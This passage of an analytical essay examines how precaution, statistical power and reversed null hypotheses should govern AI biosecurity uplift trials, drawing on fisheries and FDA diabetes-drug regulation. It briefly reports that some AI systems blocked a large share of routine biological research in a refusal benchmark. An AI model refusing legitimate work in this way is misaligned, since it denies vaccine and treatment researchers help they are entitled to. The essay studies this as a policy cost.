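Misses in this field could be expensive. *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (M'Gonigle, Jamieson and colleagues, 1994) describes how officials wrongly concluded that chlorine compounds from pulp mills did not endanger marine life or people on Canada's west coast. In 1989 the government closed crab, prawn and shrimp fisheries there because of dioxin from the mills. Preventing pollution would also have been expensive. The industry estimated that one proposed limit on these compounds would cost British Columbia's mills $1 billion, and a stricter limit another $600 million.

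Peterman and M'Gonigle proposed a remedy in 1992, which M'Gonigle and colleagues restated in 1994. They argued that after a null result, researchers should calculate the study's power to detect harm of a specified size. If the power is below 95 percent, nobody should take claims of harmlessness seriously. At 95 percent or higher, the result deserves weight, but only for the type and size of harm and the conditions tested. They chose 95 percent because it makes the miss rate equal to the usual 5 percent false-alarm rate.

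By this standard, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues offers no reassurance against a doubling or tripling of the odds of success, because they estimated its power to detect those effects at only 36 and 73 percent. It does offer reassurance against a fivefold increase in the success rate, which it had well over a 95 percent chance of detecting.

M'Gonigle and colleagues would also require companies to test a wide range of conditions and find no harm in any of them. With so many tests, though, a harmless discharge could easily fail one by chance.

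### What a null result says about costs

Hilborn and Peterman use a fisheries example in *The Development of Scientific Advice with Incomplete Information* to connect statistical power to the costs of error. A survey with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a miss rate of 40 percent finds no significant decline in a fish stock, so managers allow fishing to continue. They conclude that the managers are implicitly treating a false alarm as more than eight times as costly as a miss (0.40 divided by 0.05), although in fisheries the miss is often the more costly error.

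The figure of eight is too high because it uses the false-alarm rate from before the survey. Once the survey has found nothing, the relevant probabilities are those of a null result, which are 40 percent if the stock was declining and 95 percent if it was not. If decline and no decline were equally likely beforehand, continuing to fish has the lower expected loss unless a miss is more than 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm (0.95 divided by 0.40). The managers may still have been wrong, since overfishing can do lasting damage, but their decision didn't require an extreme view of how the two errors compare.

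By the same calculation, a fixed requirement of 95 percent power is too lenient for some catastrophic risks. If a study has 95 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a null result divides the odds of uplift by 19. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability of uplift falls to 5 percent. That is low enough to leave safeguards off if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is 100 times as bad. The requirement can also be too strict if uplift was unlikely to begin with.

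### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises the more basic objection that strong precaution "leads in no direction at all" because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. Releasing an AI model without safeguards might help an attacker, adding safeguards might block a vaccine researcher, and withholding the model might delay a treatment. A rule against doing anything that could cause serious harm would forbid the developer from choosing any of these options.

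Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people overlook some risks. They notice losses more than missed gains, give too much weight to dangers that come easily to mind, and focus on how bad an outcome would be instead of how likely it is. For example, people can easily picture a bioweapon, but few will know that a drug arrived a year late. But he accepts that it can make sense to spend money preventing unlikely disasters, such as terrorist attacks.

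Alan Randall, who writes on risk management, replies that this objection depends on two assumptions. One is that any risk, however small, triggers the precautionary principle, but most versions apply only to severe threats. The other is that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to a collection of historical cases in which they were not. But Sunstein describes these as cases where governments responded too slowly to real dangers, so the collection cannot show how often early action would have been unnecessary.

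The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a more constructive reply. He argues that a usable version of the principle specifies a harm, how much evidence of it is needed, and a precaution to take. It must be consistent, meaning that it cannot also forbid the precaution it recommends. It must also be efficient, meaning that it recommends the least burdensome precaution that passes the consistency test. Steel calls these two requirements proportionality. To apply these requirements, a decision-maker sets a safety target and then looks for the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice.

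Suppose a developer wants to prevent epidemics that would kill at least 100,000 people. If a bare possibility is enough to trigger precautions, the rule is inconsistent. It would require a filter because misuse could cause such an epidemic, and forbid the same filter because it could delay a vaccine that would have stopped one. If the rule requires evidence, such as novices doing better at dangerous laboratory steps with the model's help, it can support a filter. It would then forbid the filter only if there were comparable evidence that the filter would block vital vaccine work. If two filters meet the target, the developer should choose the one that blocks less legitimate research.

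Steel's reply shows that precaution can give usable advice, but his rule is milder than the version Sunstein attacks. Under it, a developer needs some evidence of a threat before acting and must consider the dangers of the precaution itself. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the stronger form, partly because it gives firms a clear message that they must research the risks.

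Sunstein also calls the weak version trivial because everyone already follows it. Peterman's survey suggests otherwise, since researchers in about half of those papers treated a lack of proof as evidence of no effect.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Minimising the expected loss avoids Sunstein's paralysis, but it can let very unlikely disasters determine the decision. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people has the same expected death toll as eight certain deaths. If harm has no upper limit, someone can always describe a disaster terrible enough to outweigh its tiny probability. As the harm from a miss grows, K approaches zero, and eventually no study of realistic size can justify leaving safeguards off.

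One answer is to put an upper limit on the loss. But even a limit of eight billion lives, valued at $8.75 million each, comes to $70 quadrillion. Safeguards that cost $1 billion would still be worthwhile if they had more than a 1 in 70 million chance of preventing human extinction. A much lower limit would solve the problem, but it would treat some disasters as no worse than others that kill far fewer people.

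Another answer is to ignore scenarios that are too implausible, as Gardiner does by requiring that threats be realistic. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging plausibility by scientific arguments, such as whether a threat fits existing knowledge and resembles something that has happened before. This is easier to apply than a numerical cutoff, which depends on how people divide up the possibilities. If the cutoff is 1 in 100,000, a disaster with a 1 in 10,000 chance counts, but if an analyst splits it into 100 scenarios with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each, none of them counts. Small risks also add up. If 1,000 models each carry an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, the total chance is about 1 percent.

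Decision-makers can also allow for errors in the estimates. Hilborn and Peterman note that published confidence intervals have often been too narrow, even for quantities such as the speed of light. Suppose an analyst puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the analysis is wrong and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and most of it comes from the possibility of error.

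Allowing for error can also reduce an alarming estimate. Suppose earlier evidence suggests that AI misuse will cause about 100 deaths a year, a new analysis suggests 10,000, and each could be wrong by the same factor. Averaging them on a logarithmic scale gives about 1,000. Decision-makers should usually move only part of the way towards a very large estimate from a speculative model.

Most published estimates of the risk from biological misuse are not tiny. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters estimate that a fivefold uplift would add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly risk. That is 1 in 250, which is high enough to take seriously without a special rule for remote possibilities.

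The calculation does not always favour safeguards. A quarter of the forecasters put the yearly probability of a major outbreak at 0.005 percent or less. Suppose the probability is 0.005 percent, uplift would double it, and an outbreak would kill 100,000 people. The added harm is five expected deaths a year, or about $44 million. Safeguards that cost $1 billion a year would not be worth applying even if uplift were certain. If an outbreak would kill 2.5 million people, the added harm would be about $1.1 billion a year, and $1 billion safeguards that prevented all of it would be worthwhile only if the chance of uplift were above about 91 percent.

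### What frequent false alarms do

A low bar for raising an alarm also affects how people respond to alarms, because a larger share of them are false. Suppose one model in ten gives real uplift and developers test models with the invented trial. Raising the false-alarm rate from the conventional 5 percent to 42 percent, the best rate for K = 1/10, would increase the share of alarms that are false from about 37 percent to 79 percent.

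If developers and regulators then began to ignore some of the alarms, the more sensitive test could protect less than the conventional one. The sensitive test misses only 1.6 percent of models with real uplift, compared with 24 percent for the conventional test. But if people ignored 30 percent of its alarms and none of the conventional test's, about 31 percent of the models with real uplift would go without safeguards. How quickly people would lose trust is a guess, but the sensitive test loses its advantage once they ignore about 23 percent of its alarms.

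Developers can reduce this problem by describing a precaution accurately. "We could not rule uplift out" is a weaker claim than "this model gives uplift," so people have less reason to feel misled if the model later proves harmless. Separating the claims also protects the scientific record. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Harris and Holm's objection that giving more weight to evidence of harm than to evidence of safety will distort beliefs over time. Researchers can avoid this by reporting their best estimate and its interval, while the people deciding on safeguards apply a more cautious threshold.

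Safeguards can also hinder defensive biology, the research that produces vaccines, treatments and tests for dangerous diseases. This research often requires the same knowledge as an attack. In the refusal benchmark described earlier, some AI systems blocked a large share of routine biological work.

A filter that hinders defensive research even slightly could do more harm than good. Suppose pandemics kill an average of 500,000 people a year over the long run, which is the right order of magnitude if the deaths from the 1918 influenza and COVID-19 are spread over a century. If blocked research made those pandemics 1 percent deadlier, 5,000 more people would die each year, close to the 6,000 added deaths a year that Righetti's reviewers expected from AI-assisted attacks. Nobody knows whether 1 percent is realistic, but the comparison gives developers a strong reason to exempt vetted researchers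 from broad filters.

### The sceptics' case

Some researchers doubt there is enough evidence of a threat to justify special precautions. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the public research and concluded that the language models and specialised biological tools then available posed no immediate risk. They found the existing studies speculative, immature in their methods or not fully transparent about them.

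Peppin and colleagues base part of their case on null results from small studies. They cite the RAND and OpenAI experiments as evidence that language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack, though both experiments were too small to rule out a substantial effect. They criticise the small samples but still draw reassurance from the results, much as the fisheries researchers did.

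Their stronger argument is that an attacker needs more than information and must also obtain materials, make and test a biological agent, and release it. These obstacles keep the absolute risk low, but they don't necessarily reduce the proportional effect of AI. If an attack requires six independent steps and each has a 50 percent chance of success, the overall chance is 1.6 percent. If AI makes one step certain to succeed, the overall chance doubles to 3.1 percent. If the other steps are nearly impossible, doubling the overall chance adds very little risk.

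Peppin and colleagues called for studies of the whole process and noted that none had linked access to information with the later steps. The 2026 laboratory trial has since tested some of the physical work, and its null result modestly supports the sceptics' view of models from mid-2025. But the conclusion Peppin and colleagues reached about 2024 models is weak evidence about current ones. They also recommended concentrating on AI built for biology instead of all general-purpose models, but Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic judged capable of giving significant uplift, is a general-purpose model.

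### Filters and withheld models

The objections to precaution apply less strongly to a cheap filter than to withholding a model. Suppose withholding would prevent all the harm in the earlier table but lose $60 billion a year in benefits. A developer using maximin would withhold the model, because a certain loss of $60 billion is better than a possible loss of $100 billion or $101 billion. A developer using minimax regret would release it with safeguards, because the largest regret would then be $41 billion, compared with $60 billion for withholding it and $99 billion for releasing it without safeguards.

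A developer minimising the expected loss would also release it with safeguards. If uplift has a 10 percent chance of being real and safeguards fail half the time, the expected loss is $6 billion with safeguards, $10 billion without them and $60 billion from withholding. On these assumptions, withholding is best only if it costs less than $6 billion a year. That limit rises to $50.5 billion under minimax regret and $100 billion under maximin, so the choice of rule matters far more for withholding than for a cheap filter.

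A filter is also easier to correct than a decision to withhold a model. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter within roughly two months of launch. A developer can release a withheld model later, but nobody can recover the treatments or research lost in the meantime. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is harder still to reverse, because the developer cannot take back copies people have downloaded. So the case for waiting is stronger for publishing weights than for offering access through a service the developer controls.

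Precautions can also produce evidence. Randall argues that a precaution should require less evidence if it will help people learn about the threat. A filter that records suspicious requests can do this, while a model that nobody uses provides no information about real-world misuse. For fisheries with little data, Hilborn and Peterman recommend letting fishing grow slowly, but they admit that very limited fishing reveals less about how much the stock can support. Gradually releasing an AI model to vetted users would similarly limit the danger while producing some information about use.

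A filter that costs little to run may still block important research, and one that a developer meant to be temporary may stay on indefinitely because no study is large enough to justify removing it. A developer who adopts a precautionary default should therefore decide in advance what result would justify removing the safeguards, and pay for a study large enough to have a good chance of producing that result if the model is harmless.

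## Who should have to show that a study could have found the harm?

A developer that wants to release a model without safeguards should have to show that its study could have found the harm, at least when cheaper tests have not already ruled out that harm. The developer profits from the release, controls access to the model and can pay for a larger trial. A government body should decide how much uplift the trial must exclude, because a developer would be tempted to set the figure too high. The usual way to place this duty on a company is to reverse the null hypothesis, so that the danger is presumed real until the data rule it out. The US drug regulator did this for new diabetes drugs from 2008 to 2020. The resulting trials were expensive, and none found the harm that had prompted the rule.

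### How the null hypothesis affects a developer's incentives

In the invented trial, 12 percent of people succeed with the internet alone, and a dangerous model raises this to 27 percent. The ordinary null hypothesis is that the model gives no uplift, and the developer clears the model unless the gap between the arms is significant. The reversed null hypothesis is that the model adds at least 15 percentage points, and the developer clears it only if the data reject that hypothesis at the 5 percent level. The table uses the same bell-curve approximation as before.

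| People per arm | Ordinary null: chance of clearing a harmless model | Ordinary null: chance of clearing a dangerous model | Reversed null: chance of clearing a harmless model | Reversed null: chance of clearing a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 95% | 61% | 39% | 5% |
| 75 | 95% | 24% | 76% | 5% |
| 150 | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| 300 | 95% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 5% |

Under the ordinary null hypothesis of no harm, a larger study makes a dangerous model less likely to be cleared but doesn't change a harmless model's chances. A developer who wants to release a model and doesn't know which kind it has would therefore do best to run the smallest study that outsiders will accept. Careless measurement also helps the developer, because noise makes harm harder to detect.

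Under the reversed null, the developer gains from recruiting more people, because a harmless model's chance of clearance rises from 39 percent with 25 people per arm to 95 percent with 150. The two rules give the same results at 150 per arm. When a study is weak, the public bears the extra risk under the ordinary null, while the developer has to keep its safeguards on under the reversed null.

Studies are often too weak to detect an effect reliably, even when researchers hope to find one. *The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size* (1978) re-examined 71 clinical trials with negative results. Sixty-seven of them had more than a 10 percent chance of missing a 25 percent improvement in patients' response, and 50 had more than a 10 percent chance of missing a 50 percent improvement. The problem is worse in misuse testing because the company would prefer to find no harm.

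Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks, eight of them by AI companies. Four do not give the number of participants, so outsiders cannot calculate their statistical power. Four report a non-significant result without the size of the effect, and only one has public data. These omissions do not weaken a developer's case for release under the ordinary null, but they would leave it with no case under the reversed null.

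### Is this just a higher false-alarm rate?

With 75 people per arm, reversing the null hypothesis has the same effect as raising α. The developer can clear the model only if the observed gap is below 4.5 points, which is also the threshold in an ordinary test with α at 24 percent. By the formula given earlier, that threshold is best when K is about 1/3, meaning that a miss counts three times as much as a false alarm after each is weighted by its probability. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* similarly treats burden-of-proof rules in general as a way to give some errors more weight.

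Under the reversed test, a developer can't improve a dangerous model's chance of being cleared by running a smaller study. With 25 people per arm, an ordinary test with α at 24 percent would clear 26 percent of dangerous models. The reversed test would still clear only 5 percent, because it would require people with the model to do at least 3.1 points worse than people without it.

Some risk analysts think the argument about null hypotheses is misplaced. *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* argues that risk assessment is mainly about estimating how large a risk is, and that sorting things into safe and unsafe is an outdated view of regulation. That is a good reason to publish the estimate and its interval whatever the verdict. But a developer must still decide whether to switch safeguards off, and if the interval runs from no effect to a tripling, the estimate alone doesn't settle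 whether to presume harm or safety.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

Researchers who check whether a drug impairs thinking have the same difficulty as uplift researchers. *Assessment of cognitive safety in clinical drug development* explains that a standard trial looks for a difference, which is not the same as demonstrating safety. An equivalence test can demonstrate safety by showing that any difference is too small to matter.

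The researchers first choose a margin, which in an uplift study should be the smallest effect of concern. Suppose it is 15 percentage points, and that 10 of 75 people succeed with the model and 9 of 75 without it. The observed gap is 1.3 points, with a standard error of 5.4. The researchers then run two one-sided tests. The first tests the hypothesis that the model adds 15 points or more. The observed gap is 2.5 standard errors below that, so p is about 0.006 and they reject the hypothesis. The second tests the hypothesis that the model lowers success by 15 points or more, which they also reject (p is about 0.001). They therefore conclude that the true difference is less than 15 points in either direction.

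If each test uses the 5 percent level, the researchers can get the same answer more quickly by calculating a 90 percent confidence interval and checking that all of it lies inside the margins. Here the interval runs from −7.6 to 10.3 points, so the result passes with a margin of 15 and narrowly fails with a margin of 10.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests for non-significant uplift results. But an uplift study needs only the first of the two tests, because nobody needs protection from a model that makes attackers less successful. Passing the first test shows that the model doesn't help attackers by more than the margin. Drug researchers call this a non-inferiority test and use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than the margin. Under the table's assumptions, a harmless model tested with 75 people per arm has a 76 percent chance of passing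 the first test but only a 53 percent chance of passing both, so requiring the second would burden developers without making anyone safer.

The biostatistician Irwin Bross named the main drawback in the title of a 1985 article, *Why Proof of Safety Is Much More Difficult Than Proof of Hazard*. The invented trial illustrates one reason. If a model raises success from 12 to 60 percent, about 17 people per arm are enough to detect the effect 95 percent of the time. If the model is harmless, the developer must rule out even the smallest effect of concern, which takes about 146 people per arm with a margin of 15 points and about 1,070 with a margin of 5 points.

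### The novice trial against a twofold and a threefold margin

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, a pooled analysis estimated that LLMs multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval whose upper limit was 2.62. A developer with a threefold margin could say that the trial had excluded the danger. With a twofold margin, the trial would not have excluded it, and the developer would have to keep its safeguards or run a larger study. If the plausible values follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the analysis leaves about a 13 percent chance that the true multiplier is above 2 and about a 1 percent chance that it is above 3.

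Passing the threefold margin is weaker evidence than it seems. Hong and colleagues had not planned the pooled analysis, and they chose among four versions of it by checking which predicted the data best. Anyone who picks a threefold margin now already knows that the limit is 2.62, so they know the result will pass.

The limit also depends on treating the five tasks as a sample from a wider population of similar laboratory tasks, which is a lot to ask of five. And it applies to one task at a time. If an attacker needed three new tasks and the model multiplied the chance of success on each by 1.4, the combined multiplier would be about 2.7. (For the three core tasks in the trial, the pooled estimate was lower, but its upper limit of 2.35 would also fail a twofold margin.)

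Counting dropouts as failures, as the trial did, tends to make the two arms' results more similar. That is cautious when researchers hope to find a difference, but it helps a developer who hopes to find none. The difference on the cell-culture task was not quite significant among all 153 people, but it was significant among the 128 who attended regularly (80 percent succeeded with LLMs and 62.5 percent without, p = 0.025). A safety trial should report both analyses and should have to pass under both.

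Finally, the limit applies to novices who had four hours of training and used mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case at the frontier.

### Studies that pass because they could not find anything

Reversing the null hypothesis protects against small samples but not against bad study design. Senn (1993) described this problem in drug trials that aim to show that two treatments are equivalent. If such a trial shows equivalence, as the researchers hoped, they have no proof that it could have detected a difference, because only finding one would prove that.

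A developer could pass an uplift study by choosing a task that is too hard or too easy. Suppose the task is so hard that nobody succeeds in either arm, each with 75 people. The success rate with the model is then very unlikely to exceed 4 percent, so the study easily excludes an uplift of 15 percentage points. Setting the margin as a ratio avoids this problem, because zero divided by zero is undefined. But a ratio fails when the task is too easy. If 90 percent of people succeed unaided, no model can multiply the success rate by more than 1.11, so a developer would pass any study of that task with a twofold margin.

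Cheating in the internet arm has a similar effect. If a fifth of that group secretly used the model, a true gap of 15 points would be measured as 12, and recruiting more people would make the estimate more precise but still too low. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted occasionally using AI tools, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

One remedy is to add a third group that gets help known to work, such as an expert's written instructions for the harmless task. If that group does no better than the internet group, the study could not have detected a helpful model either, so its null result is not evidence of safety. If the group does much better, the researchers have the proof of competence that Senn found missing. Adding a third group of the same size increases the number of participants by half. The comparison is probably the most convincing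 evidence a developer could offer, because it doesn't depend on assumptions about baseline rates.

The choice of comparison group also matters over several generations of models. Researchers who assess genetically modified crops sometimes test whether a new crop is equivalent to a range of commercial varieties, as *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences* describes. An AI developer might likewise compare a new model with models already on the market. If each of six generations multiplied the success rate by 1.3, each would stay within a 1.5-fold margin of its predecessor, but the sixth would raise the success rate to nearly five times the original baseline. Developers should therefore keep a fixed comparison, such as the internet without AI.

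### How the US regulated heart risk from diabetes drugs

Drug companies have already worked under a rule of this kind. Before 2008, they won approval for diabetes drugs by showing that the drugs lowered blood sugar. According to a background paper by the FDA (2018), only 3 to 13 percent of patients in the main trials of one drug, saxagliptin, had a history of coronary artery disease, and the trials of another excluded people with significant heart disease. An analysis of 42 trials then suggested that rosiglitazone, a drug already in use, raised the risk of a heart attack by 43 percent. In trials of muraglitazar, 1.47 percent of patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 0.67 percent of the other patients.

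The response was FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a guidance document that set two limits on the risk ratio for heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Before approval, a company should show that the upper end of the ratio's 95 percent confidence interval was below 1.8, which meant excluding an 80 percent increase in risk. If the upper end was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company could generally sell the drug but had to run a further trial to show that it was below 1.3. The rule applied to every new drug for type 2 diabetes, whether or not there were signs that the drug was harmful.

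The choice of limit determined how large the trials had to be. By the standard formula, if a drug has no effect on heart risk, its trial must record about 122 heart attacks, strokes or deaths across the two groups to have a 90 percent chance of excluding 1.8. SUSTAIN-6, a trial of semaglutide meant to exclude 1.8, planned for at least 122 and enrolled 3,297 patients. Excluding 1.3 takes about 611 such events, five times as many. The *Current perspectives on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes* review lists an underpowered trial as one possible outcome under the rule, and a drug with such a trial is not approved.

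Two other features of the rule would suit uplift studies. The FDA warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper limit was below 1.8. An estimate of 1.5 with an upper limit of 1.8 implies a lower limit of 1.25, so a company with that result would pass the test despite good evidence that its drug did harm. The agency also told companies to enrol patients at higher risk, who have more heart attacks and so provide more information. Nearly 80 percent of the 16,492 patients in SAVOR-TIMI, a later trial of saxagliptin, had established cardiovascular disease.

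Uplift researchers could do the same by recruiting people with some laboratory training. Detecting a doubling of the success rate with 90 percent power takes about 350 people per arm when 6.6 percent succeed unaided, but about 94 when 18.8 percent do. But AI might help trained people more or less than it helps beginners. Members of the FDA's advisory committee had the same worry about applying results from high-risk patients to everyone with diabetes.

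### What came of the diabetes rule

By early 2018, companies had reported nine heart-safety trials, had 13 more under way and had terminated four, according to *Cardiovascular Outcomes Trials in Type 2 Diabetes* (2018). Every completed trial met its safety limit, and some of the drugs reduced heart risk. The trials were also expensive. *Registry-Based Pragmatic Trials in Heart Failure* reports that one conventional trial of more than 14,000 diabetic patients at 660 sites cost nearly $250 million, including more than $56 million for monitoring. A simpler trial in another field followed 42,000 patients for seven years and cost $120 million, so some of the expense came from how companies ran their trials.

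FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) record a vote of 10 to 9 to keep requiring studies of every new drug to rule out an unacceptable heart risk, even without a warning sign. Many members wanted to replace the two limits with one, such as 1.5 before approval. By the same formula, ruling out 1.5 would take about 256 events.

The FDA withdrew the rule in a 2020 draft guidance, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, because no trial had found an increased risk of the heart problems in question. It asked instead for at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with each drug, and for at least 1,200 of the patients to be older or have heart or kidney disease. It would ask for evidence excluding a particular risk only when earlier data raised concern. According to Pink Sheet's *Diabetes Drugs*, industry called even the new figures unnecessarily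 large.

The completed trials cannot show that the rule wasted a lot of money, because companies may have dropped risky drugs early when they knew a large trial was coming, and those drugs would never have appeared in the results. The trials also changed treatment by identifying drugs that protect the heart, although the rule did not require them to look for this benefit.

The reason for relaxing the rule does not apply well to AI. After many reassuring trials of broadly similar drugs, it was sensible to expect the next one to be safe. AI models become more capable with each generation, so reassuring trials of old models are much weaker evidence about the next one.

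### When the company running the test stands to gain

A 5 percent chance of clearing a dangerous model may not deter a developer from submitting a model it suspects is dangerous. Aleksey Tetenov analysed this problem in *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing* (2016). A company knows more about its product than the regulator does, and decides whether to pay for a trial. If the product is bad, the chance that it still wins approval equals the test's error rate. The trial is worth paying for if that error rate times the profit from approval is greater than the cost of the trial. The regulator can therefore discourage every company with a bad product by setting the error rate at the cost of the trial divided by the profit. Tetenov put this rate at about 15 percent for an average late-stage drug trial, which is more lenient than the usual standard.

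For AI the calculation would probably go the other way, because uplift trials are cheap compared with what a developer can earn from a leading model. Suppose a trial costs $5 million and releasing the model without safeguards is worth an extra $1 billion. A developer with a dangerous model and a 5 percent chance of passing would spend $5 million for an expected return of $50 million. The error rate would have to fall to 0.5 percent before the expected return no longer exceeded the cost of the trial. At that error rate, the invented trial would need about 240 people per arm instead of 146 to give a harmless model a 95 percent chance of passing.

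The temptation is greater when a developer can run several trials and publish only the most favorable. If each trial had a 5 percent chance of clearing a dangerous model, a developer that ran five independent trials would have a 23 percent chance of getting at least one that cleared it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep a secure register of studies and review their methods before data collection begins, which would make unpublished attempts visible.

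In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), Bates, Jordan, Sklar and Soloff let the reward grow with the strength of the evidence. They measure evidence with an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. If the company's profit never exceeds the cost of the trial times the e-value, a company with a bad product cannot expect to earn more than it spent on the trial. In the example above, an e-value of 20 would allow a release worth up to $100 million, perhaps to a limited number of customers, and the full $1 billion would require an e-value of 200. This would suit AI services, which developers can release in stages.

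Both models assume that the company knows whether its AI model is harmful. A developer who believes its AI model is harmless will run the trial however unlikely a harmful one is to pass, and may be wrong. Removing the incentive to gamble doesn't prevent such mistakes, so the error rate also has to reflect the harm from a miss.

### Should developers carry the burden?

European regulators already put this duty on companies in several fields. *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment* explains that businesses have to produce the evidence when drugs, pesticides or food additives need approval before sale. Where no such procedure exists, consumers or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. In food safety, according to *Is scientific assessment a scientific discipline?*, the applicant must reject the hypothesis that there is an effect.

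One reason to do the same with AI is access. The laboratory trial needed models with their safety classifiers switched off, which outsiders cannot arrange for a model that runs on the company's own servers. Another reason is the burden of proof. *A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks* notes that whoever makes a claim normally has to prove it, and that either side in a dispute can be the one making a claim. A developer that cites a null result as reassurance is claiming that the model is safe enough, so it owes evidence that the study could have found the harm, even if nobody has reversed the null hypothesis.

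A leading developer can easily afford this. In the laboratory trial, 153 people attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours. At an assumed $25 an hour, their pay would total about $570,000. A trial with 350 people per arm would cost about $2.6 million in pay, plus staff and laboratory space, which is a small fraction of the cost of a heart-safety trial.

A company that pays for a study of its own product does not have to be the judge of that product, because someone else can run the study. The laboratory trial took money from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and from two philanthropic funders. The Forum and one of the other funders each had a representative on the advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design. An outside statistician assigned people to groups, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. After the trial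 had ended, the researchers reduced the amount of virus needed to pass by a factor of five. They did not yet know which group anyone was in, so they couldn't have chosen the new threshold to favour either side.

### Should governments pay?

Safety evidence is partly a public good. When one developer measures how well novices do with the internet alone, every other developer can use the result, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay for the study. Governments can use classified knowledge of how attackers work, which a company may not have.

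A shared trial would also need fewer participants. If five developers each ran a trial with 150 people per arm, they would need 1,500 in total, while one trial with five AI groups and a single internet group would need 900. An internet group that happened to do unusually well or badly would distort all five comparisons, but doubling its size would reduce that risk and still leave the total at 1,050.

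A smaller study also gives fewer people dangerous skills, which is partly why OpenAI kept its 2024 study small. Hong and colleagues reduced the danger by using harmless materials and choosing tasks that did not fit together into a real virus project, but their participants still practised techniques with harmful uses. Requiring every developer to run its own large trial would multiply this risk, which is probably the best argument for having one public body organise the work.

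There is a stronger case for governments to organise trials than to pay for them. If taxpayers pay and the null hypothesis is still "no uplift", developers still benefit from a weak study, and the government's budget determines how weak it is. Charging developers for a place in a shared trial would avoid this. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which developers test before release, preferably in partnership with national institutes, and regulators set thresholds that trigger closer oversight.

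Regulators also need to choose the margin, because a developer could choose a fivefold margin and a critic a 1.2-fold one, and each could then predict the result before the trial began. The FDA's advisers in 2008 mostly favoured a limit between 1.2 and 1.4, and its advisers in 2018 leaned towards 1.5, so experts can at least come close to agreeing. If they can't, the researchers can report the result against more than one margin. *Use of a risk characterisation approach to contextualise the safety profile* discusses both a 1.5-fold and a twofold increase in side effects for an arthritis drug.

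### Should critics first show a plausible harm?

*The unsteady state and inertia of chemical regulation* points out that a company cannot strictly prove a substance safe, and can at best test plausible worst cases and fail to find harm in any of them. A developer that had to run a trial for each danger a critic could imagine would never finish. The nine FDA advisers who lost the 2018 vote had a similar concern, and some said they voted no because the question applied the requirement even to drugs with no warning sign.

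Critics often cannot get the evidence they are asked for. According to a chapter published by the European Environment Agency, academic research on environmental hazards concentrates on a few well-studied chemicals, such as metals, and neglects little-known potential hazards. Independent AI researchers would be in an even worse position if they had to demonstrate uplift from a model they couldn't test before release.

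European rules on pesticides and bees offer a workable compromise. Companies begin with simpler assessments and need a field study only if these fail to exclude a risk. *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* says that the analysis of that study starts by assuming that the pesticide does harm, and an equivalence test has to reject that assumption.

For AI, the simpler assessment could be a set of automated tests of dangerous knowledge. A model that scored badly would need no human trial, but a high score would be evidence of a plausible harm, and the duty would then pass to the developer. In biology, leading models have probably already passed that point, since Anthropic itself judged that Claude Fable 5 could give significant uplift.

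This arrangement would spare most small developers, whose models are usually weaker. A small developer with a capable model could keep its safeguards on, because the reversed null hypothesis restricts only release without safeguards. If it wanted to remove them, a shared trial would be the affordable option, and public money would do the most good by helping to fund such trials.

### Models that change before the trial ends

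Better models can replace the ones a trial is testing before the trial ends. Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June 26 to August 22, 2025. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on August 7 and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, so the LLM group used one set of models for most of the trial and better ones at the end. The results came out in February 2026.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its scores on standard automated tests, using a formula fitted to past human trials. Researchers would run new trials only as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift crossed a threshold. This is sensible, but nine public evaluations with different tasks and methods are far too few to fit such a formula reliably.

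Until there are more, developers could set a stricter margin to allow for the next model being more helpful. If the smallest effect of concern is a tripling, and the next model might be 1.3 times as helpful as the one in the trial, the upper limit for the current model should be below about 2.3. The laboratory trial's upper limit of 2.62 would be too high. A developer would then need a larger study to clear the current model, but could also use the result for the next one.

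Open-weight models need to pass a stricter test before release. The diabetes rule allowed companies to sell a drug after excluding an 80 percent increase in risk, and to exclude a 30 percent increase later, because the regulator could still act if the second trial went badly. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can likewise respond to a bad result by restoring safeguards within days. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't withdraw them if a later trial finds a danger. The developer should therefore meet the final limit before publishing the weights, and the trial should use the model with its safeguards removed, since anyone who downloads it can try to remove them.

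## Which error rates have been proposed for uplift studies, and who should choose them?

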